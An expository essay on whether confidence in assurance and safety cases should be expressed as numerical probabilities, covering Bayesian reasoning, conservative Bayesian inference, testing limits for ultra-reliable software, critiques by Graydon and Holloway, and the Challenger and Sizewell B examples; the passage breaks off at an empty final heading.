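# Numerical Probabilities and What-If Experiments in Judging Confidence in Assurance Cases

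## What an assurance case is and what confidence in it means

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough, secure enough or otherwise fit for a particular use. When the argument is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) quotes the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact that "provides a convincing and sound argument for a claim" on the basis of tangible evidence.

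Much of the practice developed in British industry. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set goals instead of detailed rules, so companies had to make their own argument that an activity was safe. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, offshore operators had to submit safety cases. Since the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72, higher-risk residential buildings in Britain have needed something very similar.

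The alternative to an assurance case is a standard that lists what a developer must do. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) points out that DO-178C gives no explicit rationale for them. An assurance case provides a rationale by explaining why the evidence is enough for the particular system.

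The people who build a system, or a team working beside them, normally write its assurance case. Evaluators and certifiers then review the argument rather than reconstructing it from scratch, examine the parts that worry them, and sometimes commission their own analyses. The case and its review inform the decision on whether to put the system into use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, recommend that evaluators finish with a written statement of how they understood the case and what they decided. Developers of advanced AI have begun to consider the same method. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use an example case that concludes that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

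### A case in miniature

Real assurance cases contain hundreds of statements, but a very small one has all the same parts. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) discusses an example, originally from Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, about a system S with two hazards. To make the example concrete, suppose S shuts down a reactor when the coolant overheats.

- Top claim: system S is safe.
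- Subclaim A: the engineers have identified and eliminated hazard A, a temperature sensor that sticks at a normal reading.
- Subclaim B: they have identified and eliminated hazard B, a software fault that blocks the shutdown signal.
- Side-claim: the list of hazards is complete.

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The top claim is the conclusion of the whole case, and the developers argue for it from lower statements called subclaims. Each subclaim rests on evidence, meaning observations, measurements or analyses of the system and of how the developers built it. The evidence for subclaim A might be the record of trials in which engineers jammed one sensor and S shut the reactor down using the other sensors' readings. The evidence for subclaim B might be the results of a test campaign.

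Evidence needs interpreting before it supports anything useful. A test log directly establishes only that the software passed certain tests. Inferring from this that no fault blocks the shutdown signal requires some theory of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby separate claims about what the evidence is from claims about what it means, because weak cases often move from the first to the second unnoticed.

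The side-claim, which is easy to overlook, is a condition that must hold for a step of the argument to work. Both subclaims could be true and S could still be dangerous if nobody thought of a third hazard, such as a power cut during shutdown. The subclaims guarantee the top claim only if the list of hazards is complete and the engineers have considered the hazards in combination as well as singly. The logical form of the step is therefore "if the side-claim, subclaim A and subclaim B are all true, then the top claim is true." The side-claim needs evidence too, such as a report showing that a competent team carried out the hazard analysis by an accepted method.

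An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Nobody can be certain that the team found every hazard, so in practice assessors judge soundness by examining each step and its evidence and deciding whether they can accept the premises as true. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's own method for building and judging cases, assessors make this judgment before they assign any probabilities.

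A defeater is a specific reason for doubting a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. "The tests ran on last year's version of the software" is a defeater for subclaim B because it cuts the link between the evidence and the claim. A log entry showing that S once failed to trip would be a more direct defeater, because it contradicts the claim. The developers can respond by changing the system or the case, or by showing that the objection fails. When they can do neither, they have to accept the defeater and show that the remaining risk is small.

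A case is either sound or not, so soundness doesn't measure how strongly people believe the conclusion. Suppose the developers of S run a less thorough test campaign and the assessors lower their threshold to match. The case may still pass as sound, but everyone involved will believe its conclusion less strongly. Confidence is how strongly an assessor believes that a claim is true, given the argument and the evidence. When confidence is expressed as a number, doubt is one minus that number.

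### Three meanings of "95%"

A figure such as 95% can describe three things here, the first of which is the machine. If S shuts the reactor down on 95 of every 100 occasions that call for it, S has a failure rate of 5%, whether or not anyone has measured it.

A probability can also be part of a claim, as in "S works on at least 95% of demands", where a demand is an occasion on which S has to act. This is an internal probability. The claim is still either true or false, and the argument has to establish it with evidence about rates. Developers sometimes take the number from a standard instead of arguing for it. Aviation practice treats the most demanding level of DO-178C as suitable where the probability of failure must be no more than one in a billion, and level D as sufficient for one in a thousand. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that frontier AI had no such standard.

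A figure such as 95% can also be an assessor's probability that a claim is true, even if the claim contains no number, such as "S is safe". Bloomfield and Rushby call this an external probability because the assessor assigns it from outside the argument. In Hobbs and Lloyd's method, one of those in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026), every claim has such a probability, expressed as a degree of belief from 0 (believed false) to 1 (believed true).

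Two of these meanings often appear in the same sentence, as in "we are 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand". The claim is that S fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand, and the 95% expresses how strongly the assessors believe this. It does not mean that S will fail 5% of the time. The remaining 5% is the probability they give to the claim being false. In that case the failure rate is one in a thousand or higher, and the sentence does not specify how much higher.

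Barrett and colleagues give a more familiar version. A forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty. The resulting 95% measures how reliable the forecasting is, rather than describing the weather itself.

Assessors who are 95% confident in a limit of one in a thousand might, on the same evidence, be 99% confident in one in a hundred, because the weaker claim is easier to satisfy. A developer can therefore choose between a stronger claim with less confidence and a weaker one with more. But the level of confidence can't stand in for the probability being claimed. A system with a critical fault may run for years before anything triggers it, and Bloomfield and Rushby contrast being "99.9% confident" that a system has no critical faults with a reliability better than 99.9%, warning that it takes further work to get from one to the other.

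A case can also include the confidence figure in its own top claim. The developers then set out to prove "95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand", using a statistical theory of testing as support. The 95% is then internal as well, because a probability is internal if it appears inside the argument and external if it appears outside it.

### Uncertainty in the world and about the world

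These meanings reflect two different reasons for not knowing what will happen. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) illustrates them with a coin. If you toss a fair coin 100 times, the number of heads is uncertain even though you know everything relevant about the coin. This is uncertainty in the world, called aleatory or aleatoric uncertainty. If a stranger hands you the coin, the number of heads is more uncertain, because the coin may not be fair. The additional uncertainty is uncertainty about the world, called epistemic uncertainty.

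You will learn from more tosses whether the stranger's coin is fair, but they will not make the next toss of a fair coin easier to predict. For S, the number of sensors that fail in a given year is uncertain in the same way as that next toss. Whether the hazard list is complete is more like whether the stranger's coin is fair, because there is a definite answer that the assessors do not know. Studying the list further can reduce their ignorance, but sensor failures will become rarer only if somebody fits better sensors.

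In the sentence about one in a thousand, the failure rate roughly describes the first kind of uncertainty and confidence describes the second. But an assessor's confidence in a claim such as "no more than two sensors will fail during a mission" has to account for both chance during the mission and any ignorance about the sensors. Still, the second kind is the main obstacle to certainty in most cases. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, write about "the inevitability of uncertainty" in safety claims. They describe much of it as epistemic and expect expert judgement to keep its role for that reason.

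### Belief as a probability

A failure rate comes from counting, but nobody can count how often this particular list is complete. Counting is also impractical for very rare events. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that showing by tests alone that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take about a billion hours of testing, or some 115,000 years. In both cases, the usual alternative is subjective probability, a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1 that obeys the rules of probability. An assessor who gives a claim 0.95 must therefore give its negation 0.05. Two assessors can give the same claim different numbers without either making an arithmetic mistake.

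Write P(c) for the probability of a claim c before some piece of evidence e comes in, and P(c | e) for its probability given that evidence. The second is a conditional probability, and Bayes' rule connects it to the first. Let c be the claim that the software of S has no fault that blocks the shutdown signal, and let e be the news that the software has passed its tests. Suppose an assessor starts at 80% for c, takes it that fault-free software always passes, and thinks that faulty software would pass a quarter of the time. Then:

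P(c | e) = (0.80 × 1) / (0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.25) = 0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 0.94

The numerator is the probability that the software is fault-free and passes the tests. The denominator adds to this the probability that the software is faulty but still passes. Passing the tests has raised the assessor's confidence that the software is fault-free from 80% to 94%.

A what-if experiment repeats this sort of calculation with different assumed inputs, or a different structure, to see how the result changes, without asserting that any of the inputs is correct. If the chance that faulty software passes the tests is one in twenty instead of one in four, the answer rises to 99%. If it is nine in ten, the answer is 82%, so the tests have added almost nothing to the initial 80%. An assessor who reports 94% as an assessment is presenting the 80% and the one in four as real beliefs and has to justify them. Nobody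 needs to believe any of these figures in the experiment, which shows that the value of passing the tests depends heavily on how often faulty software would pass them too. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) reports an experiment on a whole argument. It sets belief in a single assumption to full, then partial, then none, and confidence in the top claim falls as belief in the assumption does.

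### The question

People disagree about whether confidence in an assurance case should be stated as a numerical probability. One view is that confidence is a probability and that people who must judge risk need its value. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue for quantitative assessment on these lines in *Confidence*. The opposite view is that claims should not be given numerical probabilities at all, because the figures suggest more precision than the judgements behind them have. Bloomfield and Rushby associate this worry with Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA. An intermediate view is that numbers should be used only in what-if experiments, to try out assumptions and learn which ones matter, while the verdict on the case rests on examining its argument and evidence.

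## The view that confidence should be a probability

The case for giving confidence a number comes mainly from people who have worked at the Centre for Software Reliability at City University in London, among them Bev Littlewood, Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, David Wright and Robin Bloomfield. Some of them had already had a similar argument about software. In the 1970s some experts held that it was meaningless to talk about a program's reliability because programs fail systematically, with the same input always producing the same failure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give the reply that eventually won in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Nobody knows beforehand which inputs will make a program fail or when those inputs will arrive, and a failure probability measures that uncertainty.

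They complain that software engineers still neglect epistemic uncertainty, such as doubt about whether the tests resembled real use. More evidence reduces these doubts but rarely removes them.

Regulators licensed Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s without putting a number on such doubts. The plant's software-based protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that they could claim greater reliability for a simpler hardware backup, which allowed the regulators to accept one in 1,000 for the software. According to Bishop and colleagues, it was unclear how confident the assessors had been in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to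 Dependability Assurance*, calls these regulators honest and extremely competent, but asks what happens to the remaining 10% of doubt if a regulator is 90% confident.

### Why a number, and why a probability

Describing confidence in words can hide disagreement. In early 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan for what became the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Their memorandum, published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*, lists shortcomings in the plan but concludes that it "has a fair chance of ultimate success". Bloomfield and Rushby, citing David Spiegelhalter, write that people interpreted "fair chance" differently and that this contributed to the invasion's failure. A percentage would have exposed the misunderstanding, even if the percentage was wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe how managers before the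 Challenger space shuttle disaster relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, while engineers had serious worries about the seals in cold weather.

A number must also follow some rules to mean anything. An assessor who is 90% confident that the shutdown system S fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, but only 80% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 100, has made a mistake, because the looser limit is easier to meet. The rules of probability expose such mistakes. They also let an assessor combine expert judgement with test results through Bayes' rule, which a scale of "low", "medium" and "high" does not.

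Saying that tests "support" a claim means little without a number for how strongly they support it. Littlewood considers a system that handles 4,602 test demands without failing. If the tests resemble real use and the test oracle (whatever decides whether each output is correct) never makes a mistake, this gives 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The same results give 90% confidence in a failure rate below one in 2,000, 50% confidence in a rate below about one in 6,700, and even about 0.0005% confidence in a rate below one in a billion.

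Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe two groups who resist expressing confidence as a probability. Some practitioners whom they respect think that nobody can estimate probabilities for design faults, and want better assurance practices without numbers. Others defend the existing standards on the grounds that nobody could demonstrate the required failure rates anyway. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between these groups means asking whose practices would lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. They accept that calculating probabilities may reveal, before a system enters service, that the grounds for confidence in it are weak, and call this "a benefit, not a defect".

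### The limits of testing

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the life of all aircraft of a type. This usually means at most one failure in a billion flight hours. The figure is more reasonable than it seems, because, as Littlewood points out, whole aircraft achieve about one in ten million hours, and roughly 100 critical systems share that risk. A regulator once told him that the Airbus A320's flight control system met the billion-hour figure. Littlewood believed that a rigorous argument would justify very little confidence in such a claim.

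Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show why. Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, so that its chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt). An observer who knows nothing about the system treats all values of λ as equally plausible. The system then runs for t₀ hours without failing. Bayes' rule gives each rate a new weight of t₀e^(−λt₀), which is small for high rates because a system with a high rate would probably have failed by now. Averaging the chance of survival over these weights gives:

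chance of surviving t more hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so however long the test has lasted, the system has only an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of reaching another billion hours is about one in a million. This is the source of the 115,000 years of testing mentioned earlier, and Bloomfield and Rushby add that testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

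This calculation assumes total ignorance, which is unrealistic, so Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer with prior beliefs. They asked what the observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing, that the system had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one example, the observer must already give it a 46% chance before the tests start, so the tests add only four percentage points.

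A developer's track record does not justify high confidence either. If a method has produced a good enough system on every one of n previous projects, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes therefore leave one chance in twelve of failure on the next project. Even this figure assumes that the new project is like the old ones and that somebody knows the old ones succeeded.

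Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no existing method could show that a system relying on complex software met such extreme requirements, and in 2011 they still thought so. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then became more important. They also said that the limit on what anyone could show depends on the system and the evidence available, correcting a common misreading that they had fixed it at one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

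### Starting with confidence in the software

Commercial aircraft nevertheless have a very good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this by what assessors know before testing begins. After closely examining how the developers designed, wrote and checked the software, assessors may be 95% confident that it contains no critical faults. Software without such faults will not cause a critical failure however long it runs.

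Let c be this prior confidence, and let q be the chance that the software fails on any one demand if it does have faults. Rushby, in *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*, writes the chance of surviving n demands as:

c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the term containing q shrinks towards zero, but c stays the same. An assessor who is 90% confident that the software has no faults can therefore give it at least a 90% chance of surviving any number of demands. Rushby explains that this is not enough, because among ten types of aircraft assessed this way, one would probably have faulty software, which might fail often. Evidence from tests or flights is needed to limit how often it could fail.

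The difficulty is that nobody knows q. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, avoid having to estimate it. If the software has already handled r demands without failing, its chance of surviving m more is:

[c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^(r+m)] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^r]

If q were close to one, the faults would have shown up almost immediately, so surviving r demands would practically rule them out. If q were close to zero, the faults would hardly matter. The worst value lies in between, where faults are rare enough to have escaped the tests but common enough to cause trouble later. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that putting all the doubt on this value gives a lower chance of survival than spreading it over several values. An assessor who uses this method, called conservative Bayesian inference, needs to supply only c and can be sure that the prediction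 is not too optimistic.

The table gives some results of this calculation. The column for no prior information uses the earlier formula, t₀/(t₀ + t), and the other columns show the worst case for each level of prior confidence.

| Further failure-free running, compared with running so far | No prior information | 50% confident of no faults | 90% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same again | 50% | 83% | 97% | 99% |
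| Ten times as much | 9% | 60% | 93% | 96% |
| A hundred times as much | 1% | 52% | 91% | 95% |

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the method by saying that after n hours without failure, an assessor with 95% prior confidence can expect another 10 × n hours without a critical failure. The table gives that outcome a chance of at least 96%, compared with 9% for an observer who starts with no information. However, the assessor's prior confidence accounts for 95 of those 96 percentage points. The worst-case probability falls gradually towards the prior confidence as the prediction reaches further ahead, so the factor of ten does not mark a threshold.

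A factor of ten would still require ten million hours of flying to cover a hundred million. Rushby credits Strigini and Povyakalo with a solution. A new type of aircraft enters service with only a few planes, so the assessors first need confidence for perhaps six months, and flight tests can provide that. Those six months then supply the evidence for the next six, when there are more planes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to start this process. Rushby calls the account a "rational reconstruction" of certification. It is consistent with what certifiers do, whether or not any of them made the calculation.

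A single failure caused by a fault reduces the probability of "no faults" to zero, which removes most of the predicted reliability. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this realistic, since operators usually withdraw a supposedly fault-free product after such a failure and look for the cause. They also warn that treating every value of q from zero to one as equally likely is less cautious than it looks. This prior implies that faulty software fails half the time on average, so a few successful demands make faults seem very unlikely and confidence rises much too fast.

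The weakest point is the value of c. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing it on how often similar development and checking have produced fault-free software, but they acknowledge that few organisations have collected such evidence.

### From doubt to risk

At one stage the Sizewell assessors seem to have reasoned roughly as follows. They were fairly confident that the software failed on fewer than one demand in 10,000. To be safe, they would claim only one in 1,000 and treat that figure as true in the plant's safety case. Bishop and colleagues asked whether this reasoning could ever be justified.

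The reasoning is risky because doubt about a failure probability can raise the chance of failure even when the best guess stays the same. Bloomfield and colleagues consider an expert who thinks the most likely value is 0.003. The true value cannot be below zero but could be many times higher than 0.003, so the expert's uncertainty extends further above the best guess than below it. If the expert is only 67% confident that the value is below 0.01, then in their model the average over all the values the expert considers possible is about 0.01. This average is the expert's probability that the system will fail on the next demand, and it is more than three times the best guess.

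Working out such an average requires the expert's full range of beliefs, which few people can describe. Bishop and colleagues therefore ask for only one statement, "I am confident to degree 1 − x that the failure probability is no higher than y." The expert's doubt is x. The chance of failure on a random demand then has two parts:

- With probability 1 − x the claim is true. The failure probability is then at most y, which contributes at most (1 − x)y.
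- With probability x the claim is false. The expert has not said how bad the system would then be, so the worst case is that it fails every time, which contributes at most x.

Adding them gives the result:

chance of failure on a random demand ≤ (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

The derivation is correct, except that the paper's "less than" should be "at most". An expert who puts all the belief in the claim at exactly y and all the doubt at certain failure reaches the limit.

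Suppose the plant's safety case requires S to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and an expert is 99% confident that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. Then x is 0.01 and y is 0.0001, and the limit is 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.010099, or about one in 100. This is ten times worse than the target, even though the expert's claim was stricter than the target. At the same 99% confidence, even a claim of one in a million gives a limit of about one in 100, because almost all of the limit comes from the 1% doubt.

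If the expert claims one in 10,000, the doubt x must satisfy x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x = 0.001 to meet the target. This gives x ≈ 0.0009, so the expert has to be 99.91% confident in the claim. Someone who believed that S was either perfect or useless would need 99.9% confidence that it was perfect. For a target of one in 100,000, the required confidence is above 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express that much confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

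The inequality implies that each percentage point of doubt about a claim can add almost a full percentage point to the chance of failure if assessors know nothing else about the case where the claim is false. Assessors can therefore justify claiming a weaker figure "to be on the safe side" only when their doubt about the stronger figure is smaller than the weaker figure itself. Bishop and colleagues call the result disappointing and unlikely to be of practical use on its own.

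A few successful tests lower the limit considerably. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that S fails on no more than one demand in 2,000. Before any tests, the limit is 0.010495, again about one in 100. After 50 representative demands without a failure, it falls to 0.000573, which is within the target of one in 1,000. Software that always fails would have failed on the first of those demands, so the remaining worst case is much less severe. More successful tests bring the limit down towards one in 2,000, but never below it unless the expert also gives some probability to S having no faults.

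The limit applies to a single demand, and Bishop and colleagues warn that beliefs that are pessimistic for one measure may not be pessimistic for another. Suppose an accident happens only if S fails twice in a row, the expert's doubt is 0.0009, and the worst case is that S always fails. The chance of two failures is then about 0.0009, because if S always fails, it will fail both times. This is some 900 times higher than the one in a million obtained by squaring the limit of one in 1,000.

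All of this assumes that x is a meaningful number. If an expert is 99% confident in the claim of one in 10,000, S misses its target by a factor of ten, but at 99.91% confidence it meets the target. Bishop and colleagues admit that it is hard to get even one or two such pairs of claim and confidence from an expert. Anyone who cannot distinguish 99% from 99.91% confidence in their own beliefs cannot use the inequality to decide whether S is good enough without further evidence.

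## The view that claims should not be given numerical probabilities

Some critics of numerical confidence say nobody has yet shown that the figures can be trusted, an objection that good research could answer. Others say a probability is the wrong way to express confidence in a claim, however carefully it is calculated, and no experiment would change their minds.

### The burden of proof

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed every method they could find for calculating confidence in an assurance case, twelve in all, from fifteen papers. Five use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables and their dependencies with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. Six use theories of evidence, such as Dempster–Shafer theory, that let an assessor leave some belief uncommitted instead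 of dividing it all between "true" and "false". One takes weighted averages.

Most of the papers present the result as a possible aid in deciding whether a system is safe enough to use. Graydon and Holloway argue that anyone who proposes a method for this purpose must show that it gives trustworthy results in all or most cases of the relevant kind. Typically, the proposers had applied their method to one small argument and obtained a plausible figure, which is not enough to show that the method works. Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods, and even one such result casts doubt on a method.

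Only two methods came with any data from people. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge steps of arguments on a five-point scale. When a student judged the same step twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point. The answers from Cyra and Górski's method differed from the students' by about as much. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but Cyra and Górski used the same data to set the method's parameters and to test it, and the students may have judged the arguments wrongly.

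Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway point out that the experts had no data on accuracy either, so their opinions may not measure it.

They suggest that better evidence would show different people getting similar figures when they apply a method to the same argument, or when they write different but acceptable arguments for the same system. It would also show that systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. Repeatable figures would not be enough, since a method that always gave a result of "medium" would be perfectly repeatable. But accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential, so a link with accidents would be hard to establish, especially for the most critical systems.

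Graydon and Holloway object that the methods are unproven. They say they have not shown the underlying theories of probability to be wrong, and they accept that the methods may have value. Graydon has also asked for the same kind of evidence where no probabilities are involved, questioning in *Formal Assurance Arguments* whether translating arguments into formal logic improves them enough to justify the cost.

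Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, replied by trying to repair the methods. They pointed out that many Bayesian networks require the probability that a conclusion is true when one of its premises is false. Hardly anyone can estimate this, and if the guess is too high, confidence stays high even after a crucial premise has failed. Their model avoids such guesses by calculating only a lower limit on belief, and it gave the results they expected on Graydon and Holloway's altered examples. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their latest method also avoids the implausible results, partly because they reject an unsound argument before calculating anything. These replies address known faults, but they don't show that typical assessors would get trustworthy figures.

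A better reply is that unaided judgement also needs to be shown accurate. Somebody has to decide whether the shutdown system S can go into service, and a regulator who reads the argument and finds it acceptable is also using a method of unknown accuracy. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, write that little is known about how people use any of these methods in practice. Graydon and Holloway anticipated this reply, arguing that if a numerical and a verbal method are equally unproven, the numerical one may be more dangerous because readers will trust it more.

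### False precision

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a safety case for an AI system in which the assessors gave probabilities to three subclaims: 48% for detecting new cyber attacks, 81% for updating the safety case and 56% for taking the system offline. Each figure assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, so multiplying them was correct and gave 21.772%. But nobody knows such inputs to the nearest percentage point. If all three were five points lower, the result would be 17%, and if they were five points higher, 28%. The extra digits in 21.772% come only from the multiplication.

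The usual example of a misleading figure comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Estimates of the chance of a main engine failure also varied, from 1 in 10,000 by the manufacturer's engineers to 1 in 300 by NASA's own engineers and 1 or 2 in 100 by an independent consultant.

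Feynman's clearest case of false precision concerns the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights, and a mathematical model predicted how deep the erosion would go. In the model, erosion was proportional to heat raised to the power 0.58, an exponent that came from fitting a line to scattered data. Some measurements were twice the prediction and others were half of it. "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" Feynman wrote. Officials also claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment. But the design did not allow for any erosion, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

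The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is a weaker example of relying on quantitative estimates than Bloomfield and Rushby suggest. Feynman quotes a 1985 NASA document that contrasts "numerical probability usage" with "engineering judgment" and associates crewed flight with the latter. A range safety officer, not the managers, had counted past failures, and he found that 121 of nearly 2,900 rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that the probability of success for a crewed mission was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

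Defenders of numerical probabilities can therefore cite Challenger as evidence for their view. The alarming estimate, 1 in 100, was based on data, while the reassuring one, 1 in 100,000, seems not to have been. Because both groups had stated numbers, Feynman could see that they disagreed by a factor of a thousand. The critics still have a point, though, because a reader cannot tell from the numbers alone that the reassuring estimate had less support.

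### The knowledge behind a number

An assessor would give heads a 50% chance with a coin known to be fair, and might give the same chance with a stranger's coin for lack of any reason to favour heads or tails. The two judgements differ in what the risk researcher Terje Aven calls "strength of knowledge". In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to assurance cases. They argue that a probability does not reveal how somebody arrived at it, and that once a calculation has combined many probabilities, nobody can tell how far to trust the result.

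In the criteria that Aven and others developed, knowledge is strong only if all of these conditions hold:

- The assumptions are very reasonable.
- Experts broadly agree.
- There are enough reliable data.
- People understand the phenomena well and have models that predict them accurately.

Hafver and colleagues adapt the criteria to single claims. The evidence must point consistently one way, even after a search for evidence against the claim. It must also have an uncontroversial meaning and come from a trusted source and a recognised method. If the evidence meets all the conditions, the assessor marks the claim true or false. A claim whose evidence falls short can still serve as an assumption if somebody can enforce it, or can notice when it fails and respond. The assessor marks any other claim "uncertain".

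These values then pass up the argument. When a step needs all of its subclaims, their combination is false if any subclaim is false, and uncertain if none is false but at least one is uncertain. If the side-claim is true, the parent claim takes the value of the combined subclaims. If the side-claim is false or uncertain, the parent claim is uncertain, whatever the value of the combined subclaims. Suppose it is certain that the engineers have eliminated both hazards of S, but nobody knows whether the hazard list is complete. The claim "S is safe" is then uncertain.

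In one example, a machine-learning tool looks for cracks in photographs of a structure, and the top claim is that it finds them as well as an expert who inspects the structure close up. In tests, the tool clearly matched experts who examined the same photographs. But the assessors could not rule out that experts would find more cracks on site than in photographs, and this doubt alone makes the top claim uncertain.

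Hafver and colleagues mention that their side-claim rule has a numerical version, with 0.5 standing for complete ignorance:

P(parent) = P(subclaims) × P(side-claim) + 0.5 × (1 − P(side-claim))

They warn against using the formula, even to find out which uncertainties matter most, because the result may suggest more precision than the assessors' knowledge supports. Suppose the assessors of S are 95% confident in the combined subclaims and have no idea whether the hazard list is complete. The formula gives 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725. A reader who sees "73% confident" would not guess that the assessors know nothing about a condition the whole step depends on.

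This is an objection in principle, because no amount of testing would let anyone tell from a single probability what it is based on. However, Hafver and colleagues take no position on the merits of the existing numerical methods.

Defenders of probability can reply that a single number loses this information but a full set of beliefs keeps it. Suppose both coins come up heads ten times in a row. Someone who is certain that the first coin is fair still gives its next toss a 50% chance of heads. Someone who began by treating every possible bias of the stranger's coin as equally likely now gives its next toss an 11/12 chance of heads, by the same rule that applied to a developer's record of successful projects. The difference in knowledge is reflected in how far each belief moves. But somebody has to choose the starting beliefs, and those can also rest on strong or weak knowledge.

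The three-valued method also loses information, because it classes both a claim that the assessors very nearly accept and one about which they know nothing as uncertain. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think assessors should improve any argument with remaining uncertainty rather than pass it. That rule is demanding in a field where some doubt always remains. Researchers also disagree about how to grade evidence, as Goerlandt and Reniers (2017) show in *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses*, a published response to Aven and his colleague Roger Flage. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real cases, so by Graydon and Holloway's standard it is as unproven as the calculations it would replace.

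### Hazards that nobody listed

Assessors can give probabilities only to claims that somebody has written down. If nobody thought of a power cut during shutdown, the case for S contains no claim about power cuts to give a probability to, but the calculation can still be completed. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, observe that a hazard analysis is unlikely to find every hazard, and that nobody can list every reason for doubting a claim.

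Bloomfield and Rushby respond by treating the completeness of the list as a side-claim with its own probability. Assessors can doubt that the list is complete even if they can't name what is missing. If they are 90% confident in the combined subclaims about hazards A and B, and 85% confident that the list is complete, the method multiplies the two to give 76.5% confidence in the top claim. If confidence in the list's completeness falls to 50%, the result falls to 45%.

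Justifying the 85% is the hard part. Feynman's discussion of the shuttle's main engines shows one way to estimate the chance of an unknown problem. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half of that period and three in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission ran each engine for about 500 seconds, so this came to 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers had not yet solved. This method doesn't require knowing what the surprise would be, but it does require a long record of earlier surprises on the same machine, which a new system doesn't have.

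Leaving out the numbers would not help either, because a reviewer who reads the argument for S can overlook the power cut just as easily. The objection is strongest when the top claim is given a high probability and nobody has examined the hazard list separately.

### Counting doubts

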